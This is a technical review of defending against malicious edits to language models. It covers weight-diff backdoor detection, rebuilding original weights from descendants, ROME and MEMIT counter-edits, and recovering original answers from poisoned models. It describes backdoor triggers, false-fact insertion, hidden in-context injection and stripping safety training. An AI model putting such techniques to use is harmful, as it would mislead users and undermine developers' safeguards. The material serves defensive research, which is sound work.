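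Analysts can still examine the largest pieces of such a difference. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that these pieces correspond to behaviours the model learned in fine-tuning. From them, they could tell that developers of commercial models had focused on areas such as mathematics, emoji or prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) translates the same pieces into words from the model's vocabulary, which could expose a backdoor without requiring analysts to guess the trigger.

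In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) measured how often this kind of reading succeeds and how often it raises a false alarm. He fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, many times. In some versions, a secret phrase in the prompt made the model write code that contacted a web address ending in ".invalid" instead of the ".test" address the task asked for. A script compared each version's weights with the original's and made a one-page list of the words the change affected most. For a backdoored model, one row of the list showed that the change favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". No such row appeared for any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

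A large language model then read the page, along with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models. When the statement said that the redirect was intended, it flagged only one of the 47. The hospital has a similar problem, since nobody can identify an unwanted change without knowing which changes were intended.

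The method missed all 48 backdoors that Bulut had trained with LoRA and all 12 that altered a single character of the address. Comparing the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks took less compute and let the same reader catch 46 of the 47 and 41 of the 48. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method. For now, a defender with both copies should compare their outputs as well as their weights.

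All these comparisons need the right reference model. *Unmerge* (2026), a study of removing data from image classifiers, tested subtracting the wrong starting weights. They came from a model with the same architecture and from the same software library, but from a separate training run. Every variant of the method failed catastrophically, because the difference now included everything that distinguished the two training runs. A defender who compares a suspect model with the wrong ancestor would likewise see large differences that no edit caused.

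### Rebuilding a lost original

Sometimes no copy of the original survives, but several models descended from it do. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, by Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, showed in 2024 that descendants can be enough if their makers used LoRA and merged the result into the weights. Each merged matrix is then

W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the original matrix, which all the descendants share, and Mᵢ is the low-rank change in descendant i. The researchers look for one W and a set of low-rank changes that together reproduce all the descendants as closely as possible.

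They can't solve for W and every Mᵢ at once, so they alternate between two easy steps, starting with the average of the descendants as a rough estimate of W. In the first step, they estimate each Mᵢ by subtracting the current W from that descendant and keeping only the largest components of the difference, up to the rank of its LoRA. In the second step, they subtract each Mᵢ from its descendant and average the results to get a better estimate of W. They then repeat both steps with the new W.

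Suppose three descendants have each added 9 to a different diagonal cell of a three-by-three matrix:

- The average of the three is too high by 3 in every diagonal cell.
- Subtracting the average from the first descendant leaves 6 in its own altered cell and −3 in the other two. The largest piece is the 6, so this is the first estimate of its change.
- Removing 6 from that cell leaves it 3 too high in the first descendant and correct in the other two. The new average is therefore too high by 1.
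- The next rounds reduce the error to 1/3, then 1/9, and so on.

The method needs no training data and never runs the model, but it does need the rank of each change. The researchers estimate this by subtracting the descendants from one another. The original cancels out, and the rank of what remains is at most the sum of the two LoRA ranks. This estimate was right in every one of the hundreds of combinations tested. The subtraction can also reveal a model that descends from a different original. When the researchers mixed a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, with descendants of version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank.

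Five descendants were enough to recover the original weights of Stable Diffusion and of an image classifier. For Mistral 7B, the researchers used 12 descendants from ordinary instruction training, or 8 from preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers people rate more highly. They measured the mean squared difference from the true weights in each layer, then averaged its base-10 logarithm over the layers. With 12 descendants the average was −16.5, compared with −8.7 for a descendant with no recovery applied, so the typical squared error shrank by a factor of more than ten million. With the 8 preference-trained models, the average fell from −9.9 to −22.1.

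The researchers chose this average of logarithms because it plays down the few layers that are recovered badly, but a defender has to run the whole model, including those layers. They also compared text from the recovered and original models. For the instruction-trained descendants, the match was very close on average but varied a great deal depending on which 12 were randomly chosen. Recovery is also harder at higher LoRA ranks. With five descendants of the image classifier, it worked well up to rank 16 and much less well at rank 32.

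The experiment is now two years old, but its main restriction still matters. Horwitz and colleagues expected fully fine-tuned models to be the hardest case. The differences in Gemma and Mistral are full-rank, so the method has no low-rank change to separate from the original. For LoRA descendants, rebuilding is needed only when the LoRA has been merged into the base model, because if it comes as a separate file with an unaltered base model, the defender already has the original.

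### A malicious edit in a descendant or in the ancestor

Horwitz and colleagues did not test malicious edits, but the structure of the method suggests how it would treat them.

If only one descendant was edited, the edit is part of that model's own change, Mᵢ, so the shared estimate of W can leave it out. The analyst must allow Mᵢ a higher rank, because a ROME edit on top of a rank-16 LoRA in the same matrix generally produces a change of rank 17. With the limit fixed at 16, the weakest of the 17 components would be left over, and averaging would carry a fraction of it into the estimate of W. The analyst should be able to detect the extra component when estimating the rank, since the edited model would differ from each sibling by one rank more than expected.

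The defender may not need the algorithm. In the Mistral experiments, LoRA changed only the attention matrices, whereas ROME and MEMIT edit feed-forward matrices. Descendants like these would all have the same feed-forward matrices except for the edited model, so the defender could copy the original matrix from any of the others.

By contrast, if the edit was made to the common ancestor, all the descendants share it. The method would then rebuild W + D, and adding descendants would only make it reproduce the falsehood more exactly. To remove the edit, the defender would need a model that branched off before it was made, or a method that does not depend on comparison.

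### Recovering a model from before its safety training

Horwitz and colleagues wanted to warn developers who publish only the safety-trained versions of a model and assume that nobody can recover the original. They were not trying to repair models, but the same calculation removes safety training if the developer applied it with LoRA and released several versions. The researchers used it to recover the weights Mistral 7B had before its preference training. They knew of no defence, and a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

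Other ways of undoing safety training do not necessarily return the original weights. VentureBeat reported on a researcher, Morris, who started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and tried to bring it much closer to its state before alignment. This can restore the general behaviour of a base model, which continues text, but it does not guarantee that a particular fact or weight is restored. A defender reversing an edit needs to restore at least the fact.

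A model rebuilt by exact recovery lacks whatever the descendants learned separately, which may include all their safety training. The defender would have to train it again before letting anyone use it.

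## Editing a known false fact back to its original answer

A defender who knows exactly which answer is wrong can edit that fact again without reference weights, related models, or anything saved from before the attack. For example, if PoisonGPT names Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, the defender can run ROME again on the same subject with "Neil Armstrong" as the new object.

Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, tested how well a second edit restores the original answer. They call this second edit a rollback, although they restored no saved weights and subtracted no update matrix.

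### Editing a fact and editing it back

The researchers used records from CounterFact and two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each record, they tested the original model, inserted the false answer and tested again. Then they swapped the original and false answers in the record, ran the same editing method again and tested a third time. They reset the model before moving to the next record.

One record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. One of its rewordings ends with "Danielle Darrieux, a native", and its neighbourhood prompts are about other French speakers, such as Léon Blum.

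ROME edited one fact at a time and MEMIT edited in batches. The third method, localized fine-tuning, trains one layer's feed-forward weights on the new statement by ordinary gradient descent. It is usually run with a limit on how far each weight can move, but Caddeo and colleagues turned the limit off. They ran this method only on GPT-J, and memory failures left 859 of the 1,000 records.

They also measured perplexity on 1,000 ordinary sentences and divided it by the original model's perplexity, so a ratio of 1 means no change. In each cell below, the first figure is for the edited model, where the intended answer is the false one, and the second is for the counter-edited model, where the intended answer is the original one.

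| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Neighbourhood success | Median perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100% → 99.9% | 97.7% → 96.1% | 75.6% → 78.4% | 1.0001 → 1.0001 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.5% → 98.9% | 80.9% → 96.2% | 77.0% → 78.4% | 1.0001 → 1.0002 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100% → 99.9% | 99.8% → 97.9% | 79.0% → 83.9% | 1.0001 → 1.0004 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100% → 99.7% | 95.5% → 98.3% | 81.3% → 83.5% | 1.0003 → 1.0003 |
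| GPT-J, localized fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | 97.0% → 99.5% | 10.2% → 99.3% | 1.02 → 1.08 |

After the counter-edits, the model almost always ranked the original answer above the false one again, both on the edited prompt and on rewordings of it. But efficacy compares only those two answers, so a model that would answer Italian still passes if it ranks French (the original answer) above English (the false one).

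### How close the repaired models come to the originals

Caddeo and colleagues tested the original models, but their results tables give efficacy, paraphrase success and neighbourhood success only for the edited and counter-edited models. Their significance tests also compare those two with each other, so they can show that a counter-edit changed something, but not that it restored the original behaviour. Only the perplexity ratios refer to the original model.

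Meng and colleagues published the missing kind of figure when they introduced ROME. They tested the unedited GPT-J on 2,000 CounterFact records, so their sample differs from that of Caddeo and colleagues but comes from the same dataset. This table shows how often GPT-J prefers the true answer to the false one:

| Prompts | Original model | After ROME counter-edit | After MEMIT counter-edit | After fine-tuning counter-edit |
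|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | 83.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Rewordings | 81.4% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| Related subjects | 83.0% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 99.3% |

The original model preferred the false answer in roughly one case in six, so a perfect restoration would score about 84% on efficacy. The counter-edits score nearly 100% because they install the true answer in those cases too. A defender who wants a truthful model will welcome this, but it doesn't restore the model's original behavior.

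After edits with ROME or MEMIT, the model does about as well on related subjects, on average, as the original model, but it may do better on some individual facts and worse on others.

The 99.3% for fine-tuning is probably a sign of damage, although it looks like the best repair in the table. Neighbours in CounterFact share the original answer, so all of Darrieux's neighbours speak French. The first round of fine-tuning seems to have pushed the model towards answering English for nearly everyone, which cut neighbourhood success to 10.2%. The second round then pushed it towards answering French for nearly everyone, which is correct on these prompts. Questions about native English speakers would test this explanation, but the benchmark has none for this record.

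Perplexity also suggests that fine-tuning damaged the model. The median perplexity ratio rose from 1.02 after the edit to 1.08 after the counter-edit, and the worst case rose from 1.68 to 2.53, so the second round of training moved the model further from the original. These results may not apply to fine-tuning with the usual limit on weight changes. Meng and colleagues found that neighbourhood success after false edits was 10.3% without the limit and 78.6% with it, though they also edited a different layer.

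A counter-edit may restore the original model's preferred answer without restoring the original probabilities. On average, the unedited GPT-J gave the true answer only 7.2 percentage points more probability than the false one. After a ROME edit, the intended answer led by 99.4 points. A counter-edit uses the same procedure, so it probably gives the original answer nearly all the probability, even though the unedited model favored it only slightly. Caddeo and colleagues did not publish the probabilities after a counter-edit, and they suggest KL divergence as a finer measure for future work.

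### Why the second edit does not cancel the first

ROME's formula explains the difference. Its update is (new value − current value)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k), so uᵀk = 1.

- The attacker writes the false value v₁ into the original matrix W, with the update D₁ = (v₁ − Wk)uᵀ. The edited matrix now returns v₁ for k.
- The defender writes a value v₂ into the edited matrix. The current value is v₁, so the update is D₂ = (v₂ − v₁)uᵀ.
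- Adding the two gives D₁ + D₂ = (v₂ − Wk)uᵀ.

The false value v₁ cancels out, leaving the matrix that ROME would have produced by writing v₂ directly into the original matrix W. This matrix equals W only if v₂ equals Wk, the value that W returned for k.

In the background example, W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]], the key is (1, 0), and the attacker's edit produced [[0, 0], [4, 3]]. Suppose the defender's search settles on v₂ = (2.5, 0) instead of the original (2, 0):

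- The gap is (2.5, 0) − (0, 4) = (2.5, −4), so D₂ = [[2.5, 0], [−4, 0]].
- The counter-edited matrix is [[2.5, 0], [0, 3]].

The model may well give the original answer again, because (2.5, 0) is close to (2, 0). But the top-left cell is still 0.5 too high, which affects every key that overlaps with (1, 0). For example, the key (1, 1) now returns (2.5, 3) instead of the original (2, 3).

The defender can't aim for Wk, because computing it requires the original matrix. ROME instead searches for any vector that makes the model give the wanted answer. With Meng and colleagues' settings, the search stops after 20 steps or once its loss falls to 0.05, by which point the answer has a probability of about 95% or more. If the original model gave that answer a probability of 30%, the search raises it well above the original value.

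The penalty in ROME's search doesn't correct this either. It compares completions of "[subject] is a" with those of the model before the current edit. In a counter-edit, that is the tampered model, so if the attacker's edit changed those completions, the penalty helps preserve the change.

The derivation also assumes that both edits use the same key and the same C. This is reasonable if both sides edit the same layer with the same code, because the parts of the model that produce the key come before the edited matrix. But the key is an average over random prefixes, and the defender's prefixes may differ from the attacker's. Suppose the defender's key is (3, 1) and the defender somehow knows the exact original value for it, (6, 3):

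- The edited matrix returns (0, 15) for (3, 1), so the gap is (6, −12).
- Dividing by kᵀk = 10 gives D₂ = [[1.8, 0.6], [−3.6, −1.2]].
- The counter-edited matrix is [[1.8, 0.6], [0.4, 1.8]].

For the attacker's key, (1, 0), this matrix returns (1.8, 0.4), which undoes nine tenths of the change. For the unrelated key (0, 1), the original and edited matrices both returned (0, 3), but this matrix returns (0.6, 1.8), so the mismatch has damaged a fact that the attacker did not change.

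If the defender edits a different layer, the attacker's update stays intact in its matrix, and the counter-edit has to outweigh its effect.

*OneEdit* (2024) describes an editing system that avoids these problems by storing each update it makes. When a user changes a fact that the system has edited before, the system removes the stored update before writing the new answer, so edits to the same fact never accumulate.

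### Why MEMIT is less tidy

*Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) divides ROME and MEMIT into the same two stages. Both methods search for a new value and then change the weights to produce it, but MEMIT's weight change produces that value only approximately.

For one fact in one layer, MEMIT's update is

D = (v − Wk)kᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹

The extra kkᵀ means that the update closes only part of the gap. In the small example, with C as the identity matrix, it closes half:

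- The attacker aims for (0, 4), and the value moves from (2, 0) to (1, 2).
- The defender aims for exactly the original value, (2, 0), and the value moves to (1.5, 1).

A quarter of the attacker's intended change remains, even though the defender had the perfect target. In a real model, the fraction that remains depends on how heavily the editing method weights old knowledge against new.

Spreading the edit over several layers adds a second difficulty. Caddeo and colleagues edited five layers of GPT-2 XL and six of GPT-J. Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT to update the layers in order and recompute the keys after each one, because changing one layer alters the input to the next. The attacker's changes are already in place when the defender starts, so only the first edited layer still has its original key. Because the keys in the later layers differ, the defender's updates do not cancel the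 attacker's, even if every target is right.

A model can behave well after a counter-edit even if its weights are not cleanly restored. In the tests, MEMIT's counter-edits restored the preference for the original answer about as well as ROME's, and no model's perplexity rose by more than 0.5%.

However, they may leave more of the false answer behind. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) edited a fact to one new answer and then to another, and measured how far the first new answer's probability fell. It fell by 97% with ROME and only 32% with MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and by 94% and 89% on GPT-J. The second edit wrote a third answer instead of the original one, so an edit back to the original might do better.

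### Facts with several right answers

Li and colleagues also edited facts to a false answer and back, then compared the result with the original model. They chose questions with several right answers, such as which awards the writer Uri Avnery received. The second edit restored one right answer, and they checked what had happened to the others.

With ROME on GPT-J, both edits succeeded more than 99% of the time. But 67% of the other correct answers were less probable than in the original model when the false answer resembled the correct ones, and 79% were less probable when it did not. These percentages include even tiny drops, so random changes alone would give about 50%. Higher percentages are expected if an edit concentrates probability on a single answer.

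Having MEMIT write three right answers at once reduced the problem. The share of other right answers that lost probability fell from 57% to 2% when the false answer resembled the right ones, and from 72% to 4% when it did not. The probabilities of the right answers also came closer to those in the original model. But the editing success rate dropped from nearly 100% to 94% and 80%, and the defender has to know several of the right answers.

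### When ROME breaks the model

For 4 of the 1,000 records, ROME wrecked both models. Caddeo and colleagues count a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. An intact GPT-2 XL or GPT-J scores well under 100 on text of this kind. The same four records caused the collapses in both models, and the counter-edit rescued none of them. These are the average perplexities over the two models:

| Prompt | Edit | After the edit | After the counter-edit |
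|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is a twin city of | Warsaw → Istanbul | 1,380,000 | 75,000 |
| Moscow is a twin city of | Amsterdam → Miami | 1,610,000 | 418,000 |
| Arthur is located in | Illinois → California | 27,600 | 17,800,000 |
| Bay, which is located in | Philippines → Italy | 19,300 | 124,000 |

Caddeo and colleagues suggest that geography may be the cause. Many places share a country and a city can have several twin cities, so a change to one fact could spread to others.

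Earlier work points to a different cause. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested every CounterFact record and found that a single ROME edit collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 of 21,919 cases and GPT-J in 85, which is also about 4 in 1,000. Their examples include the same Arthur edit, but also edits about Minecraft, the iPhone and the Xbox, which have nothing to do with geography. In most of these cases, the subject is one common word at the very start of the prompt, as it is in all four prompts in the table.

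Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the collapses to a discrepancy between ROME's published formula and its released code. The formula uses one key throughout, the average over random prefixes. The code uses that average, k, in some places and the plain key without any prefix, p, in others:

D = (v∗ − Wp) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹p)

With a single key, the denominator is small only if the key is small, but with two keys it can be close to zero whenever they point in very different directions. If C is the identity, k = (1, 0) and p = (0.01, 1), the denominator is 0.01, and dividing by it makes the update 100 times larger.

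The two keys differ most when the subject is the first word. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first token has none, so its internal vectors differ from those of the same word later in a text. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 in the collapse cases, compared with 9.6 in normal cases on GPT-2 XL and 12.8 on GPT-J. Newer models such as Llama 3 avoid this failure because their tokenizers put a special token before the text.

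The discrepancy probably explains the four collapses that Caddeo and colleagues saw, but this is an inference. They ran ROME through EasyEdit, a public library of editing methods, and say they did not alter the algorithms. Yang and colleagues used the same library when the Arthur edit collapsed GPT-2 XL. The form of the prompts and the rate of collapse also match. But Caddeo and colleagues do not report the denominators or say which version of the library they used.

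If the inference is right, what remains after the second edit explains why it did not help. The two updates add up to a single edit that writes v₂ but still contains the small denominator. On these figures, any difference between v₂ and the original value becomes a few hundred times larger than in a normal edit, so a mismatch that would normally go unnoticed can keep the model broken.

The search for v₂ also runs on a model that no longer processes ordinary text properly, and a slight change in the prefixes can change a tiny denominator by a large factor. Either problem could explain why the Arthur and Bay counter-edits made things worse.

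Using one key throughout prevents the collapse. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key everywhere, the highest perplexity on GPT-2 XL's collapse cases was 71, compared with 26,085 for the released code. However, the edits took hold in only 5% of those cases, because the test prompts begin with the subject and so produce the plain key. Putting random text before each prompt raised success to 100%, but a defender can't make every user do that.

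Gupta and colleagues also tried using the plain key everywhere, which reached 99.9% efficacy over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J. This method may suit prompts that start with the subject, though they do not report results separately for the collapse-prone facts.

A defender should therefore use corrected code and measure perplexity before and after the counter-edit. If the malicious edit has already collapsed the model, editing the same fact again is unlikely to repair it.

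### What the defender has to know

A counter-edit requires the suspect model's weights, some ordinary text to estimate C, and very little computing. Meng and colleagues report that a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds. The defender must also know two things.

A defender needs to know the edited fact in the direction that the attacker stated it. ROME attaches an edit to the subject of the statement, so it treats "Marie's husband is Jacques" and "Jacques's wife is Marie" as separate facts. When Li and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J to edit a fact in one direction and then change the reversed version, the second edit reduced the first edit's answer by only 0.06%. A defender who notices the falsehood in its reversed form could correct that version and leave the attacker's edit in place.

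Reversing the edit also requires the original answer. ROME's formula overwrites whatever value is there, so it can be used without knowing the false answer, but it does need an answer to write. An encyclopedia will usually provide the true answer, but the original model did not always give that answer.

Caddeo and colleagues made each counter-edit with the attacker's method, layer and prompt, on a model that had not changed since the attack. They did not try to reverse a ROME edit with MEMIT, or to repair a model after a long series of edits. A real defender will often have to guess the method and the layer, and could do worse than their results suggest.

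## Evidence that the original answer survives inside an edited model

A counter-edit needs the original answer, which the defender usually has to look up. If the malicious edit didn't erase that answer, the defender may be able to recover it from the edited model without a clean copy of the model.

ROME does erase information from the matrix it edits. In the small example, the edited matrix returns (0, 4) for the key (1, 0), and nothing in it shows that it used to return (2, 0). But a language model has dozens of layers, and the unedited ones may also contribute to the original answer. The edit also takes full effect only on its own key. Suppose some text before the question changes the subject's key to (0.2, 1). The original matrix would return (0.4, 3) for this key, and the edited one returns (0, 3.8). The difference, (−0.4, 0.8), is a fifth of the change the edit makes for its own key,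 so the model might still give the original answer.

### Contexts that bring the old answer back

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *superficial editing* for edits that work on the plain question but fail in certain contexts. In one example, an update rather than an attack, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as the US president. When the researchers added the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same prompt, the model answered Biden again.

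The tests used three kinds of prefix: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question stating the original fact. The table shows how often edited models gave the original answer to prompts based on CounterFact with these prefixes. Without a prefix, the same edits scored at least 98% on efficacy.

| Model and editing method | Wikipedia summary | Repeated answer | Question |
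|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEND | 35% | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROME | 56% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 35% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 54% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEND | 42% | 43% | 41% |

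On the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the rates for MEMIT were higher, between 66% and 79%.

These rates don't show how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues started from facts that the unedited model answered correctly and kept only the prompts that had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND return to the old answer. Every prefix names or describes that answer. If "Joe Biden" appears several times in the prefix, the model may repeat the name whether or not its weights still hold the fact. A prefix naming someone who was neither the old nor the new answer would have tested this, but the researchers report no such control.

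To find out where the old answer comes from, they examined the residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. They ran the edited model on a prompt with and without the prefix. Then they copied one vector at a time from the prefixed run into the plain run:

- At the last token of the subject, copying a vector from the earlier layers made the new answer less likely.
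- At the last token of the prompt, copying a vector from the later layers had a larger effect, and the original answer overtook the new one.

They also used the *logit lens*, which turns an intermediate vector into a probability for every token by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if no layers remained. At the subject, the prefix weakened the new answer in the earlier layers, but the original answer still ranked below it. At the end of the prompt, a few late attention layers sharply raised the probability of the original answer, while the feed-forward layers lowered it.

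When the researchers set the output of selected late attention layers to zero, the original answer no longer overtook the new one. They then switched off only the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that most favoured the original answer. On LLaMA edited with ROME, the probability of the original answer fell from 57% to 36%, while the probability of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%. The original answer was still more likely than the new one, so these heads account for only part of the effect.

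Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. However, the prefix contained the old answer or a description of it, and attention moves information between tokens, so the heads may have been copying the answer from the prefix. Switching them off would lower the old answer's probability in either case, so these experiments can't distinguish stored knowledge from copying. Distinguishing them requires prompts that don't mention the old answer.

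### Reading the old answer in intermediate layers

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, had already run tests with such prompts. They used edits to delete facts from GPT-J and then tried to extract them. Each attack produces a short list of candidate answers and succeeds if the deleted answer is on the list. They tried three attacks:

- The first uses the logit lens to collect the likeliest tokens at several layers.
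- The second also uses the logit lens, but collects the tokens whose probability rises or falls most between one layer and the next. A deleted answer often becomes likely in the middle layers and disappears by the last one.
- The third needs no access to the model's internals. The attacker asks the question in different words and collects the answers.

In the main test, ROME edits made GPT-J answer "dummy" instead of a fact from CounterFact. With 20 candidate answers, the logit-lens attacks recovered the original answer in up to 38% of cases, and rephrasing recovered it in 29%. With one candidate, the best attack succeeded in 18% of cases. The highest success rate for this kind of deletion was 89%, for MEMIT edits on zsRE.

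Patil and colleagues also tested edits that write in a false answer, as a malicious editor would. The table shows how often the original answer was among 20 candidates.

| Editing method and dataset | Likeliest tokens at each layer | Largest rises and falls | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 99.2% | 99.8% | 20.1% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 98.6% | 98.8% | 36.4% |
| ROME, zsRE | 20.7% | 45.1% | 10.4% |
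| MEMIT, zsRE | 89.7% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

The near-perfect figures for CounterFact may overstate how much survives. A question about someone's mother tongue has only a few dozen common answers, so a list of 20 tokens could include French even if the model retained nothing about that person's language.

Such a list is of little use to a defender. It doesn't show which candidate is the original answer, and finding Paris in a middle layer doesn't stop the model from answering Rome. A defender could use an encyclopedia to identify the true candidate, but would then have little need for the list.

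Someone editing a model can also remove traces of the original answer. Patil and colleagues tested a version of ROME that makes predictions from the intermediate layers as uncertain as possible about the answer. It cut the success of the logit-lens attacks on CounterFact from as much as 38% to 2.4% or less. They designed it to protect private data, but someone inserting a falsehood could use it to hide the original answer. Rephrased questions still recovered the answer in 28% of cases, so an answer may survive even when logit-lens attacks fail.

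### Recovering answers for facts outside the training set

Two studies from 2026 change the edited model's output instead of reading its intermediate layers. Neither puts the old answer in the prompt.

Holmov and colleagues trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that sets some weights of the edited matrix to zero. They used 3,000 separate ROME edits to train a single mask and tested it on edits to 1,700 other facts. The mask had no information about those facts, so it could not have supplied the answers. With the mask on, GPT-2 XL preferred the original answer to the edited one in 82% of the new cases, LLaMA-3.2 in 79% and Qwen2.5 in 68%. Without it, the rate was below 2% for all three. The masks removed 10% to 15% of the weights in the edited matrix.

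The success rate was lower for relations that were absent from training, at 77% on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the result to the strength of the signal that the edit adds. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was about 35 times the usual size. Later attention layers responded strongly to this signal, and the edited answer outweighed the original one. The mask removed the surge in attention, while the feed-forward layers after the edit behaved much as they had in the original model. When the researchers ran ROME with the mask in place, only 38% of edits succeeded, compared with 98% normally. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original answer without erasing it.

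The late attention layers promote the edited answer in these experiments, but Xie and colleagues found that they promote the original one. The two findings are compatible if late attention layers pass on whichever answer is stronger in the earlier tokens.

The mask also helped some models that ROME had severely damaged, a problem that counter-edits failed to repair. In the worst case listed, it cut perplexity from 21.8 million to 55, still above the unedited GPT-2 XL's score of about 18. It could do some harm to models that were working normally. For example, it raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5 after MEMIT edits to LLaMA-3.2.

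Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered answers without changing any weights. They placed 16 learned vectors in front of the prompt, where the vectors for ordinary words would go. They trained these vectors on 1,000 edited facts and tested them on 1,000 others, across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. On average, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts. Masks scored 73% on the same test. With ordinary text in place of the learned vectors, the rate was 49%.

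The vectors seem to work partly by changing the subject's key, as in the small example. In models edited with MEMIT, they shrank the edit's contribution by 82% for GPT-2 XL, 87% for GPT-J and 64% for Llama 3. But the reduction was similar for facts that the vectors failed to recover, so weakening the edit is not enough by itself to recover a fact.

The same vectors also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models, on average, from 36% to 55%. One reason may be that many test prompts are ambiguous. "Johannes Bugenhagen speaks" can continue with "German" or with "to the press", and the vectors may make the model more likely to state a fact. A defender who uses them could therefore get correct answers that the original model would not have given, which is useful but does not restore the original model's behavior. Baser and colleagues also caution that recovering an answer does not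 show that the knowledge is intact in any particular part of the model.

Both groups used the original model's outputs in training. Their results are good evidence that most of the original answers survive, but a defender without a clean copy of the model could not follow the same procedure. Removing the largest singular components of an edited matrix does not require a clean copy.

### Edits placed in the prompt

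An attacker can also change a model's answer with text alone. In-context editing puts a false statement before the user's question, along with example questions answered in line with such statements. The weights do not change, so they still hold the original answer. Testing a recovery method on these edits therefore shows how often it succeeds when the original answer is still there.

This becomes an attack when someone between the user and the model, such as a company that offers the model through its own app, adds the text without showing it to the user. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes in-context edits among the ways to inject false knowledge. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, one in-context method raised the share of questions answered as the attacker wanted from 22% to 60%, while ROME raised it to 99%.

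An in-context edit changes a model's answer by adding text to the prompt, and an operator who can identify that text can delete it. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied how to recover the original answer while the text is still in the prompt, in *How to Make LLMs Forget*. After in-context edits to GPT-J, more than 60% of the original top answers were still among the ten most likely, judging by the first token.

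They then trained *reversal tokens*. These are extra vectors that go between the editing text and the question and make the model disregard what came before them. Training changes only these vectors and leaves the model's weights as they are. It compares three sets of next-token probabilities:

- P_o is the model's output for the question alone.
- P_r is its output for the editing text, then the reversal token, then the question.
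- P_n is its output for the reversal token and then the question, with no editing text.

The quantity to minimize is

loss = KL(P_r ‖ P_o) + KL(P_n ‖ P_o)

where KL is the KL divergence, here weighted by the probabilities named first. The first term is large when the editing text still affects the answer. The second is large when the reversal token changes the answer to a question that nobody has tampered with. Without it, training could produce a token that cancels edits but disturbs ordinary questions.

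Suppose the model, given only the question, assigns 60% probability to Paris and 40% to Rome. With the editing text and a poorly trained token, it assigns 10% to Paris and 90% to Rome, so the first term is 0.55. With the token but no editing text, it assigns 50% to each, so the second term is 0.02. Training would mostly reduce the first term here, because the token barely changes the model's answer when there is no editing text.

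Youssef and colleagues measured how often the edited model's next token matched the unedited model's. They trained sets of one to ten tokens, with five training runs for each set size.

| Model | No reversal token | One token, average | Ten tokens, average | Best single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 57.8% | 71.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-J | 2.2% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 82.4% | 84.4% | 86.0% |

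On the two larger models, one token did almost as well as ten. On GPT-2 XL, results varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points for one token.

Reversal tokens also change some of the model's answers to questions that come without an edit. On average, the answer stayed the same for 84% of these questions on GPT-2 XL, 86% on GPT-J and 91% on LLaMA 3.1. Youssef and colleagues suggest adding the tokens only when a detector flags an edit. Their detector uses the model's ten highest next-token probabilities and caught 83% to 86% of edited prompts. On a test set in which half the prompts were edited, 12% to 20% of the prompts it flagged were unedited.

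Only the model's operator could deploy these tokens, because training them requires the weights and using them means inserting vectors directly into the model's input. The operator also has to know where the user's question begins. The tokens make the model answer as if the question stood alone, so they would probably also weaken legitimate instructions or documents that come before it. An operator who added the false text on purpose has no reason to use them.

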